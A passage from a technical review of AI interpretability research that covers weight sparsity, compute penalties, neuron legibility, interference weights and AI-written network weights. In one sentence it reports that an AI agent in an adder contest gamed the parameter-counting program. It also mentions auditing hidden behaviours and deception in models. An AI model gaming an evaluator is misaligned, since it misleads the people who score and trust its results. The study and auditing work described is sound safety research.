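The processor's ordinary cores can skip single zeros, but they are about 16 times slower than its tensor cores. Doing a thousandth of the arithmetic on them would therefore be at most about 60 times faster, not 1,000. Fetching scattered weights also takes extra time. Gao and colleagues found that the ordinary cores were faster than the tensor cores when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If the two are about equal at 1%, a model with 0.1% nonzero weights would run about ten times faster on the ordinary cores than on the tensor cores.

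NVIDIA's chips also have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. It can at most double the speed, even if more of the weights are zero, and the researchers usually got a smaller speedup.

Training is harder to speed up. Each step needs three large multiplications for every weight matrix:

1. The weights times the activations, to compute the layer's output.
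2. The weights times the errors from the next layer, to pass the errors back.
3. The activations times the errors, to compute an adjustment (a gradient) for each weight.

Of the three matrix multiplications in a training step, the first two involve the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices to compute the adjustments to the weights. Only the adjustments to weights that are kept after the step matter, but the training procedure can't determine which weights to keep until it has computed all the adjustments. The three multiplications take about the same amount of arithmetic in a dense model, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster.

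The optimizer adds to the memory needed for training. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A model with a billion weights needs two billion of these numbers, even if only a million weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues tried storing only the most important ones, but the models trained noticeably worse.

They also start with a dense network and remove weights steadily over the first half of training. Averaged over the whole run, about a quarter of the weights are nonzero, so even a chip that could skip every zero would make training only about four times faster. Their largest, sparsest models did better when this stage was stretched over 80% of training, which raises the average share of nonzero weights to about 40%. In other experiments they removed most of the weights within the first few steps and got a similar final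 loss, so the extra computation from starting dense may be avoidable.

Dead neurons waste computation, because the chip still does their arithmetic even though they contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues hope to revive them by giving them new starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues already do this in their Sparse Transformer, where every 1,000 steps they reset any neuron active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens.

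A rough calculation suggests that hardware and software account for the whole compute penalty, and that the sparsity constraint itself adds no arithmetic. If only 1 in 1,000 multiplications involves a nonzero weight, a sparse model that takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense one does only 0.1 to 1 times as many useful multiplications. This is plausible because the position of each nonzero weight also stores information, about 11 bits at this level of sparsity. But the 100 to 1,000 range is an estimate that may cover several levels of sparsity, so the calculation is only a guide.

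Better engineering probably can't remove the whole penalty. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring, because any weight might have to reach any arithmetic circuit. They conclude that weight-sparse models can't match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best models. As one compromise, they want to try a weight-sparse mixture of experts, which would let the chip skip whole experts even though it can't skip single weights.

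### What better software can recover

Zeros in the activations are easier to exploit because when a neuron is inactive, the chip can skip all the weights that carry its output, and these can be stored side by side. But *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard software for sparse operations often runs slower than the dense version, partly because listing the positions of the nonzero values takes time.

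In March 2026 the team, from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, released new kernels, which are small programs that run on the graphics processor. Their main change is to list the active neurons while the chip is still computing the activations. Each block of results gets its own short list before it leaves the chip's fast memory, which avoids a separate pass over the data. A second kernel reads the lists and fetches only the weights that the active neurons need. Training needs a further step because a few tokens activate far more neurons than the average token. The software packs the activations for most tokens tightly and stores the exceptions in the ordinary dense form.

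Cetin and colleagues used ReLU and added a small penalty on the average size of the activations. This made more than 99% of the activations in the MLP blocks zero, with a negligible effect on performance. The zeros let models with billions of weights run up to 20.5% faster and train up to 21.9% faster.

The gain is real but small, given how many activations are zero. The MLP blocks in these models have three weight matrices, and the chip must use all of the first to compute which neurons are active. If the blocks account for 80% of a model's arithmetic, about 47% of the total remains even if the other two matrices need no computation, so the model could run at most 2.1 times as fast.

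The Sparse Transformer has the same limitation. TopK has to compute all 8,192 neurons in a layer to find the eight largest, so perfect software could skip nearly all the arithmetic for the second matrix but would still have to do all of it for the first. The MLP blocks would then need about four times as much arithmetic as those of the dense model with the same loss, instead of eight. Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about how much computation this needs, since mixture-of-experts models often have MLP layers 8 to 64 times wider without a matching rise in compute. But those models can skip most of the work because a router picks the experts before they run.

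Cetin and colleagues were trying to make models faster, and zeros alone don't make neurons readable. Anthropic's models with one active neuron at a time still had neurons with several meanings. Still, Cetin and colleagues' result shows that a constraint of the kind used for legibility can save money in models with billions of weights.

### What each design costs

The penalties are in different units, and most of the designs have only been tried at one scale:

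| Design | Largest scale tested | Cost | Unit of cost | What becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Hundreds of millions of weights, nearly all zero | 100 to 1,000 times | Compute at equal capability | 15% of the nonzero weights sampled, and a few circuits |
| SoLU with layer norm | 50 billion weights | Within 5% | Size of an equally good ordinary model | 42% of neurons, against 33% in an ordinary model |
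| Sparse Transformer | Five layers, children's stories | 8 times | MLP neurons at equal loss | Most MLP neurons, but not attention |
| Sparse attention | 7 billion weights | About 2% | Loss | Which tokens exchange information, but not what they exchange |
| Brain-inspired modules | Small networks | 0.5 points | Accuracy on handwritten digits | The layout of the modules |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | About 30 billion weights | None, since it saves compute | Compute at equal performance | Each token's route, and the themes of some experts |
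| KAN with named inputs | 48 parameters | 13% | Error after conversion to a formula | The whole formula |
| KAN in a language model | 10 million parameters | 4%, and half the speed | Loss, and time to generate text | The shape of each curve, but not what its axes mean |
| Concept bottleneck | 8 billion weights | 11%, or 26% after instruction training | Benchmark score against other open models | How concepts affect the final scores, but not the 32 layers below |

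Constraints that reduce a language model's performance less seem to leave more of the model hard to understand. Sparse attention, experts and concept bottlenecks all work in models with billions of weights, but each leaves most of the computation as opaque as before. Weight sparsity is the only constraint here that applies to nearly every weight, and it reduces performance by far the most.

Giving up more performance doesn't guarantee legibility, though. Even in Gao and colleagues' model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no reliable rule for 85% of the nonzero weights they sampled. The Sparse Transformer seems to offer the best tradeoff, since most of its MLP neurons are readable and it needs less than ten times the usual number of them, but nobody has shown that this works on harder text. The only fully readable network in the table is the tiny KAN for reactor steel, which fits Rudin's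 claim about structured data with meaningful features.

The pattern rests on few cases, and some of the costs, such as the 2% for sparse attention, reflect limits that the developers chose.

The penalties may also change with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in one 100,000 times larger. The penalty for a legible design could likewise shrink or grow with scale. Steerling-8B's fixed list of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger model, which tends to reduce the penalty. With weight sparsity, larger models are harder to keep legible, which tends to increase it.

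### How many years behind?

A compute penalty can be converted into a delay if compute grows at a steady rate:

delay in years = ln(penalty) / ln(yearly growth)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and growth in training compute could slow to that rate if developers can't keep increasing their share of the chips.

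| Compute penalty | Delay at 5 times a year | Delay at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |

If a legible model needs 100 times as much training compute as an equally good dense model, a developer who otherwise keeps up with the trend can train one today that is about as good as the dense models of 2.9 years ago. This assumes that training compute grows about fivefold a year, which still looks reasonable for now. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chip performance per dollar also rises about 49% a year, so their computing power may be growing about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year.

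The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for Gao and colleagues' goal, a legible model at the level of GPT-3. If GPT-3 was on the trend line when it came out in 2020, a legible version would need as much compute as a leading training run from sometime between 2023 and late 2024. A large company could afford that now, if the penalty doesn't grow and the model stays legible at that size.

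Loss has fallen much faster in 2026, which complicates converting a loss gap into time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A legible model whose loss is 0.05 too high would be 2.3 years behind at the old rate but less than four months behind at the new one. However, a one-year lag now corresponds to a loss gap seven times as large as before.

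If the loss fell faster because of better training methods, and those methods work equally well for legible networks, the delay from a 100-fold penalty could shrink by the same factor of seven, from 2.9 years to about five months. If the methods work only for dense networks, the penalty itself would grow.

A third possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of compute at once. In that case the fast rate won't last. Mowshowitz also notes that the sample of code is small and that one researcher suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The delays in the table therefore seem a safer basis for planning than nine months of unusually fast progress.

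A model that lags in loss may lag less in capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that even with pretraining loss held fixed, openly released reasoning models improve about half as fast as the best open models do. If that held for a legible design, a model 2.9 years behind in loss would be about 1.4 years behind in capability. Weight-sparse models probably couldn't benefit this much, because reinforcement learning requires generating a great deal of text, which also takes these models 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

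The cost of running the model could matter more to a business than the delay. A customer who pays a dollar for an answer from a dense model would pay about $100 for one from a legible model with a 100-fold penalty. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the legible answer would take 11.5 years to fall to a dollar, and dense models would be far cheaper by then. A developer in a competitive market is therefore very unlikely to choose weight sparsity for its main product. A 2-fold penalty would mean a delay of five months, which is a serious disadvantage in this industry, but some developers might accept it if customers or regulators valued legibility enough.

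An agreement between developers could reduce the disadvantage. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposes that each company stop at a common limit on loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. A developer with a legible design would reach the limit later, but its rivals would have to wait there, and legibility might help it get permission to continue sooner. However, Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods, which would benefit dense models too.

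## Can ordinary dense networks be read well enough without a redesign?

A design that takes 100 times as much compute to train makes sense only if people can't understand ordinary networks well enough. The main reason to think they couldn't was that single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In autumn 2026, several researchers reported that this mixing is much rarer than most of the field had believed.

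### Are the neurons already legible?

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped find some of those examples in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The most famous is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In another example, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata looked again and found that no later neuron reads that combination.

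Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Under superposition, they should have packed unrelated concepts together instead.

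Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern early in training and later extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. Knowing its history makes the combination seem less arbitrary, but a description of the neuron still has to include both patterns.

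For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Each neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is called a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. Better tools account for some of the difference. For example, one neuron responded to the Titanic and to several passages that seemed unrelated because the tool analyzed only the preceding text. In many of those passages, the next word was "boat".

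Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how broadly a single job is defined and how strong an activation must be to count. The activation threshold matters because the SoLU neurons described earlier often had one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that wasn't designed to be legible. To check how much weak activations matter, the team first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each input, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The team calls that increase modest, but by the conversion used earlier it is equivalent to about a 1.6-fold difference in compute.

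AI agents then ran experiments on single neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model that read a description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a passage about Utah would be a harder test. In a more convincing experiment, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others, though they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

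Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes "John" more likely both in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in unrelated text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

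The first replies to Cammarata's essay were mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' computation. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that South African experts considered the findings unverified. All of these comments came before the companion paper, which supplies some of the missing tests. Cammarata agrees that some readers took the claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

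A later objection is harder to answer with better scores. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that researchers originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

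In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. This is early evidence that neurons are readable enough to be useful for some safety work.

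### Connections that make predictions worse

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a person would also have to read the connections between neurons to follow the computation. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic examined the connections in a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 256 channels and about 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026).

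Units in a transformer mostly affect one another through the residual stream, so the researchers calculated a virtual weight for each pair, which combines what one unit writes to the stream with what the other reads from it. If a token writes 1 to one channel and 2 to another, and an output reads those channels with weights of 3 and −1, the virtual weight is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The units here were tokens, positions, outputs and the features of a transcoder that replaced the MLP block. The small model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters, so training can't set each one separately, and some become large only as a side effect of others.

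For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call useless or harmful virtual weights interference weights.

They scored each virtual weight in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove it. Effectiveness is how far it shifts the model's predictions, and it is much cheaper to compute. For a weight that feeds a single output token, their formula reduces to

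effectiveness = ½ × average of a² × p × (1 − p)

where a is the amount the weight adds to the token's logit and p is the token's probability. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.25 scores 0.375. Adding 2 to one with a probability of 0.0001 scores only 0.0002, because other parts of the model have already ruled that token out. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

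The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Helpful and harmful ones occur at every size, although the most effective ones are overwhelmingly helpful. The researchers then removed the least effective virtual weights to see whether a small, readable set would remain:

| Share kept | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
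| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |
| 1% | 3 million | Large |

Most of the interference is easy to remove, but what remains is far too much to read. Nearly half of the virtual weights that Turner and colleagues sampled helped at least slightly, but keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million. That is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that the problem is the units they chose, and that the model may look much sparser in terms of others, such as whole languages or parts of speech.

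The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have weakened some of the harmful connections. But the finding doesn't depend on whether neurons are clean, because "IN" and "utions" are both tokens and the connection between them bypasses the MLP block.

Cammarata and the Anthropic team could therefore both be largely right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects many concepts to be squeezed into the residual stream but not into the neurons. The stream is narrower and has more to carry, and Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise. This arrangement would also explain why Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for so few single weights in dense models. If so, weight-sparse training mainly helps make the connections readable, since the neurons may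 be readable without it.

### Splitting weights into simpler pieces

Researchers have also tried to rewrite a trained model's weights in a more readable form. In parameter decomposition, they split the weights into pieces that add up to the original. Training favours pieces that are simple and need only a few of their number on any one input. A small matrix shows why this can help:

[3 1; 1 3] = 2 × [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

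The semicolons separate rows. The first piece adds the two inputs and sends twice the sum to both outputs, while the second sends their difference to the outputs with opposite signs. Only the first piece produces a nonzero output for inputs of 1 and 1, and only the second does for 1 and −1, a division that can't be seen in any one of the four original weights.

Pieces like these are called rank-one because each reads one combination of inputs and writes one combination of outputs. An early method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, allowed more complicated pieces. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses rank-one pieces and switches off random subsets of them to learn which ones matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the subsets whose removal does the most damage, and the resulting method produced the 150-piece circuit for "The princess lost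 her crown". Linsefors notes that this method found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas a network that packed extra computations into its neurons should need more pieces than neurons.

These methods require a lot of training. A cheaper option appeared in August 2026, when Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones:

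W ≈ A × B, with at most *K* nonzero entries in A and B together

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. The method alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed. It reduces the error on activations from a small sample of text, so it uses its limited connections for inputs the model actually receives. It can also work from the weights alone, but the result is less accurate when *K* is small.

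Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix in GPT-2. Their replacement came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives, including transcoders, needed about a million. It also needed fewer connections to reproduce the model's behaviour on four tasks. The method again needed fewer connections when applied to one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder because the errors accumulated:

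| Model, each with 26.8 million nonzero weights | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposed GPT-2 after further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Weight-sparse model trained from scratch | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

After further training of its nonzero weights, the decomposed model performed as well as one trained sparsely from the start, using less than 1% as many tokens. That count excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but anyone with a finished dense model doesn't need to repeat that training. A bigger limitation is that about a third of the decomposed model's weights are nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

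The units are also far from simple. GPT-2's MLP output matrices have about 2.4 million weights each, and the decomposition gives each matrix about 767 units. In the main comparison, the decomposition has half as many nonzero weights as the original, so a unit would have roughly 1,500 connections on average. Yan and colleagues mostly measured how compact the circuits were, not how well people understood them. They did inspect six important units from a number-comparison task, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

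### Linking a dense model to a sparse one

Gao and colleagues tried another way to learn about an existing dense model. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside it and connected the two with what they call bridges, one before each attention module and each MLP block. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's activations at that point into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back.

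The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, but training also penalises errors in the conversions. Some training runs start processing a text in one model, pass through a bridge, and finish in the other, with a penalty if the predictions differ from the dense model's. Without these penalties, the sparse model could learn the same tasks in an unrelated way, and studying it would reveal nothing about the dense one.

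The researchers tested the bridges by changing a readable part of the sparse model and using the decoder to turn that change into an edit of the dense model's activations. Suppose one sparse channel is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, and the decoder maps an increase of 1 in that channel to a change of (0.3, −0.5) in two dense channels. Switching from a double to a single quote lowers the sparse channel by 2, so the edit adds (−0.6, 1.0) to the dense channels.

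In the first experiment, editing the quote type this way made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quote. The second experiment concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, as `while True` does and `return True` does not. The edit again pushed the dense model in the intended direction, but less strongly. The bridges therefore capture something the dense model uses, though perhaps only part of it. Both experiments involve simple code and small models.

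Sparse training takes so much compute that making a bridged copy of a whole frontier model would be impractical. Gao and colleagues suggest a sparse copy that covers only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This copy could be much smaller because it wouldn't need the model's other abilities. An auditor could look for the circuit behind a refusal in the copy, change it, and then use the bridge to check whether the same change affects the original.

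The difficulty is choosing the text to train the copy on. A copy trained on known examples of deception might miss new forms, which are the ones an auditor would most want to find. Starting the same job with Shone and Dunlap's neurons takes far fewer resources, although the neurons don't provide a circuit.

### Is there a short description to find?

All these methods assume that a model's behaviour has an explanation simple enough to be useful. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott dispute this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A large model can take up terabytes, and they doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp could keep most of what matters. They recommend studying patterns across the whole network, as scientists do with other complex systems, rather than reconstructing its behaviour from single neurons and circuits.

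This argument applies to legible designs too. Sparse weights can remove accidental complexity, but they can't simplify a task that is itself complicated. A model that can reproduce a million facts has to store them somewhere, however neatly it is organised. Gao and colleagues describe a similar pessimistic case, in which circuits for complex behaviour remain too large for people to follow even in a sparse model. The interference study also gives the sceptics some support, since the "readable" version of a one-layer model was larger than the original.

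One reply is that people rarely need to understand everything at once. Programmers repair operating systems that none of them could explain in full. But this works because other programmers kept the parts separate, and the evidence on experts and modules suggests that trained networks are less cleanly divided. Some behaviours have short explanations. For example, Gao and colleagues' model counts brackets by averaging, and researchers used this explanation to predict its mistakes correctly. Nobody has yet found a short explanation for anything like a model's long-term goals.

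Another reply is that the reader could be an AI. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a 20-word description of each would total about 9 million words. A person would need more than 600 hours to read that, but it is a modest amount of text for a group of AI agents. Cammarata already recommends using agents to test explanations at scale, and Tigges and colleagues had agents write the descriptions.

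That makes the length of an explanation less of a problem, but the explanation still has to be accurate. A list of what each neuron does is little help in understanding how thousands of them combine to produce an answer, and small errors in the descriptions could add up. Tigges and colleagues tested whether a description could stand in for one neuron's strong activations. Replacing a whole layer with its descriptions would be a much harder test, and would better show whether an AI could work from them.

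## Have AI systems written or edited network weights directly?

People have long been able to set a network's weights without training when they knew exactly what the network should compute. In 2026 AI systems started doing this too, and some have changed the weights of working language models.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates short programs written in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations match what a transformer can do. The `select` operation determines which positions to read from, as attention does, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. Other operations work on one position at a time, like an MLP block.

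A simplified example is a program that checks whether more than a quarter of the tokens so far are opening brackets:

share = aggregate(select(all positions so far), is_bracket)

answer = share > 0.25

A person can compile it in three steps:

1. In the table of token vectors, set channel 1 to 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for every other token.
2. Leave all the query and key weights of an attention head at zero, so that it attends equally to every position. One value weight of 1 reads channel 1, and one output weight of 1 writes the average to channel 2.
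3. Use two MLP neurons to compute ReLU(100 × share − 25) − ReLU(100 × share − 26), which is 0 for shares up to 0.25 and 1 for shares of 0.26 or more.

After `x = [ [`, the share is 2/4 and the answer is 25 − 24 = 1. After `x = [ 1 , 2`, the share is 1/6 and the answer is 0. The network needs only nine nonzero numbers, and every channel has a known meaning because the compiler assigned it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the legibility comes from the compiler, not from anything the network learned.

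ALTA, a 2024 compiler, turns each rule in a program into one MLP neuron, according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025). Tracr builds a new transformer for each program, while *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) compiles exact circuits into models that are already trained. According to that paper, Tracr relies on features many current language models lack, such as biases in the MLP blocks. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes similar projects that put a processor and a file system inside small Qwen models, and adds a small trained network in the same way. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, still describes the field as severely limited in program size and in the operations it can compile.

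### The contest to build the smallest adder

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then turned the problem into a public contest called AdderBoard, with separate rankings for trained and hand-coded weights.

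The model has to use attention and write its answer one digit at a time. The code around it must be general enough to run any other transformer, so that code can't track carries for the model. Each entry is tested on 10,000 random additions and ten difficult ones, such as those with long chains of carries.

The parameter counts are surprisingly low because a number used in several places counts once and fixed codes for token positions don't count. One hand-coded entry has an official count of 36, but its author's write-up, *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, gives 95 if every nonzero number in the matrices counts. *TinyAdder*, which presents a 9-parameter design, acknowledges pushing the rules by generating many weights from a few numbers. The smallest counts therefore measure how few numbers it takes to specify the weights, and the networks themselves use more weights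 than that.

In April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. Hand-coded entries can be smaller because they don't need weights that training can find. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained model with 57 parameters and lists Claude as a co-author.

The leaderboard gives limited evidence that AI systems did the hand-coding. Only 7 of the 21 hand-coded entries list an AI tool, and the smallest of those 7 has 33 parameters. The six hand-coded entries with fewer parameters list none, although an entrant may have used AI without listing it. AI tools are more common in the trained category, where 12 of 19 entries list one.

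*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports a clearer case from October, in which an AI agent working only from the rules designed a 5-parameter adder in eight minutes for $1.05. The adder got all 10,010 test additions right. In the next session, the agent gamed the program that counts parameters.

| Adder | Parameters | Weights | AI system named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first answer | 6,080 | Trained | Claude Code |
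| Codex's first answer | 1,644 | Trained | Codex |
| Best trained entry on the leaderboard | 62 | Trained | SuperchargeAI and Claude Code |
| MicroAdder | 57 | Trained | Claude |
| Best hand-coded entry that names an AI tool | 33 | Hand-coded | Claude Code and Gemini |
| Best hand-coded entry on the leaderboard | 10 | Hand-coded | None |
| Infinity Machine's adder | 5 | Designed by an agent | Infinity Machine |

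### How a hand-coded adder works

The 36-parameter adder is one of the easiest to follow. Its author wrote it with little help from AI, and recalls that Claude Code didn't fix any bugs and kept "correcting" things that were unusual on purpose. The model keeps a running total and writes out the digits of whatever remains. With two-digit numbers, it would work out 58 + 67 = 125 like this:

1. An attention head works out each digit's place value from its distance to the marker before the number. Its attention to the marker falls by a factor of ten with each token, because its score falls by ln 10 and e^(−ln 10) = 1/10. The 5 therefore gets ten times the place value of the 8. All the numbers have a fixed length, with zeros in front if necessary, so the 5 and the 6 get the same place value.
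2. A second head combines the digits, each multiplied by its place value: 50 + 8 + 60 + 7 = 125. The model never computes a carry separately, because 8 and 7 simply add 15 to the total.
3. To choose the hundreds digit, the model compares 125 with the midpoint of each digit's range: 50 for 0, 150 for 1, 250 for 2 and so on. The closest is 150, so it writes 1.
4. Digits after the equals sign count as negative, so writing the 1 lowers the total to 25. The closest midpoint for the tens is 25, so the model writes 2, which leaves 5.
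5. For the last digit, 5 is exactly halfway between 4.5 and 5.5, so the design rounds up and writes 5.

Each digit's score is the negative of its distance from the total. Two ReLU neurons can compute a distance, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Attention can only average, so the second head actually produces 125 divided by a number that depends on the length of the text. The model divides the midpoints by the same number, so the same midpoint is still closest. Ordinary attention weights must also sum to one, which would break the tenfold steps, so the design uses a variant without that requirement.

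The model needs 64-bit numbers because one activation has to hold an 11-digit total. Language models normally use 32 bits or fewer. The author doubts that training could find this solution.

Other hand-coded adders work one column at a time. Some use a position code that repeats every 11 tokens, so that attention can find both digits in a column. They then compute the carry with a ReLU neuron.

### Networks that AI systems wrote from scratch

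*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks in a single reply, without running any code. Astra's network for a miniature version of Breakout has 20,486 weights and scored 517 points. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training, though that is probably a weak baseline.

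Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also examined the original network, which has only 815 nonzero weights. It computes where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks. Two AI models separately translated one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Networks written this way are about as legible as Tracr's because they too began as programs, which Astra designed and then expressed in weights.

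That method needs a program to start from. Schoolchildren learn a procedure for addition, and a few rules are enough to play Breakout, but nobody has written down a procedure for most of what a language model does. The 36-parameter adder's author makes the same point about writing poetry.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops, and its three networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training the same network gives 97%. Astra's general knowledge of what digits look like therefore helped, but much less than the data did.

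Training can't easily fix a written network's weaknesses. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a single standard training update removed most of a written network's ability to play a game.

Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a way to use data without training all the weights. An AI system wrote a program that fills 97% of a language model's storage with tables of statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. The model's perplexity was 11% lower than that of a model with as many trained parameters but no tables. The tables are read by an ordinary network, whose 103 million weights still need training.

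### Editing a language model that loops

AI agents have also edited trained language models. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics. This model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could run code on the weights and had 50 chances to run the model on a batch of problems, but it couldn't compute gradients.

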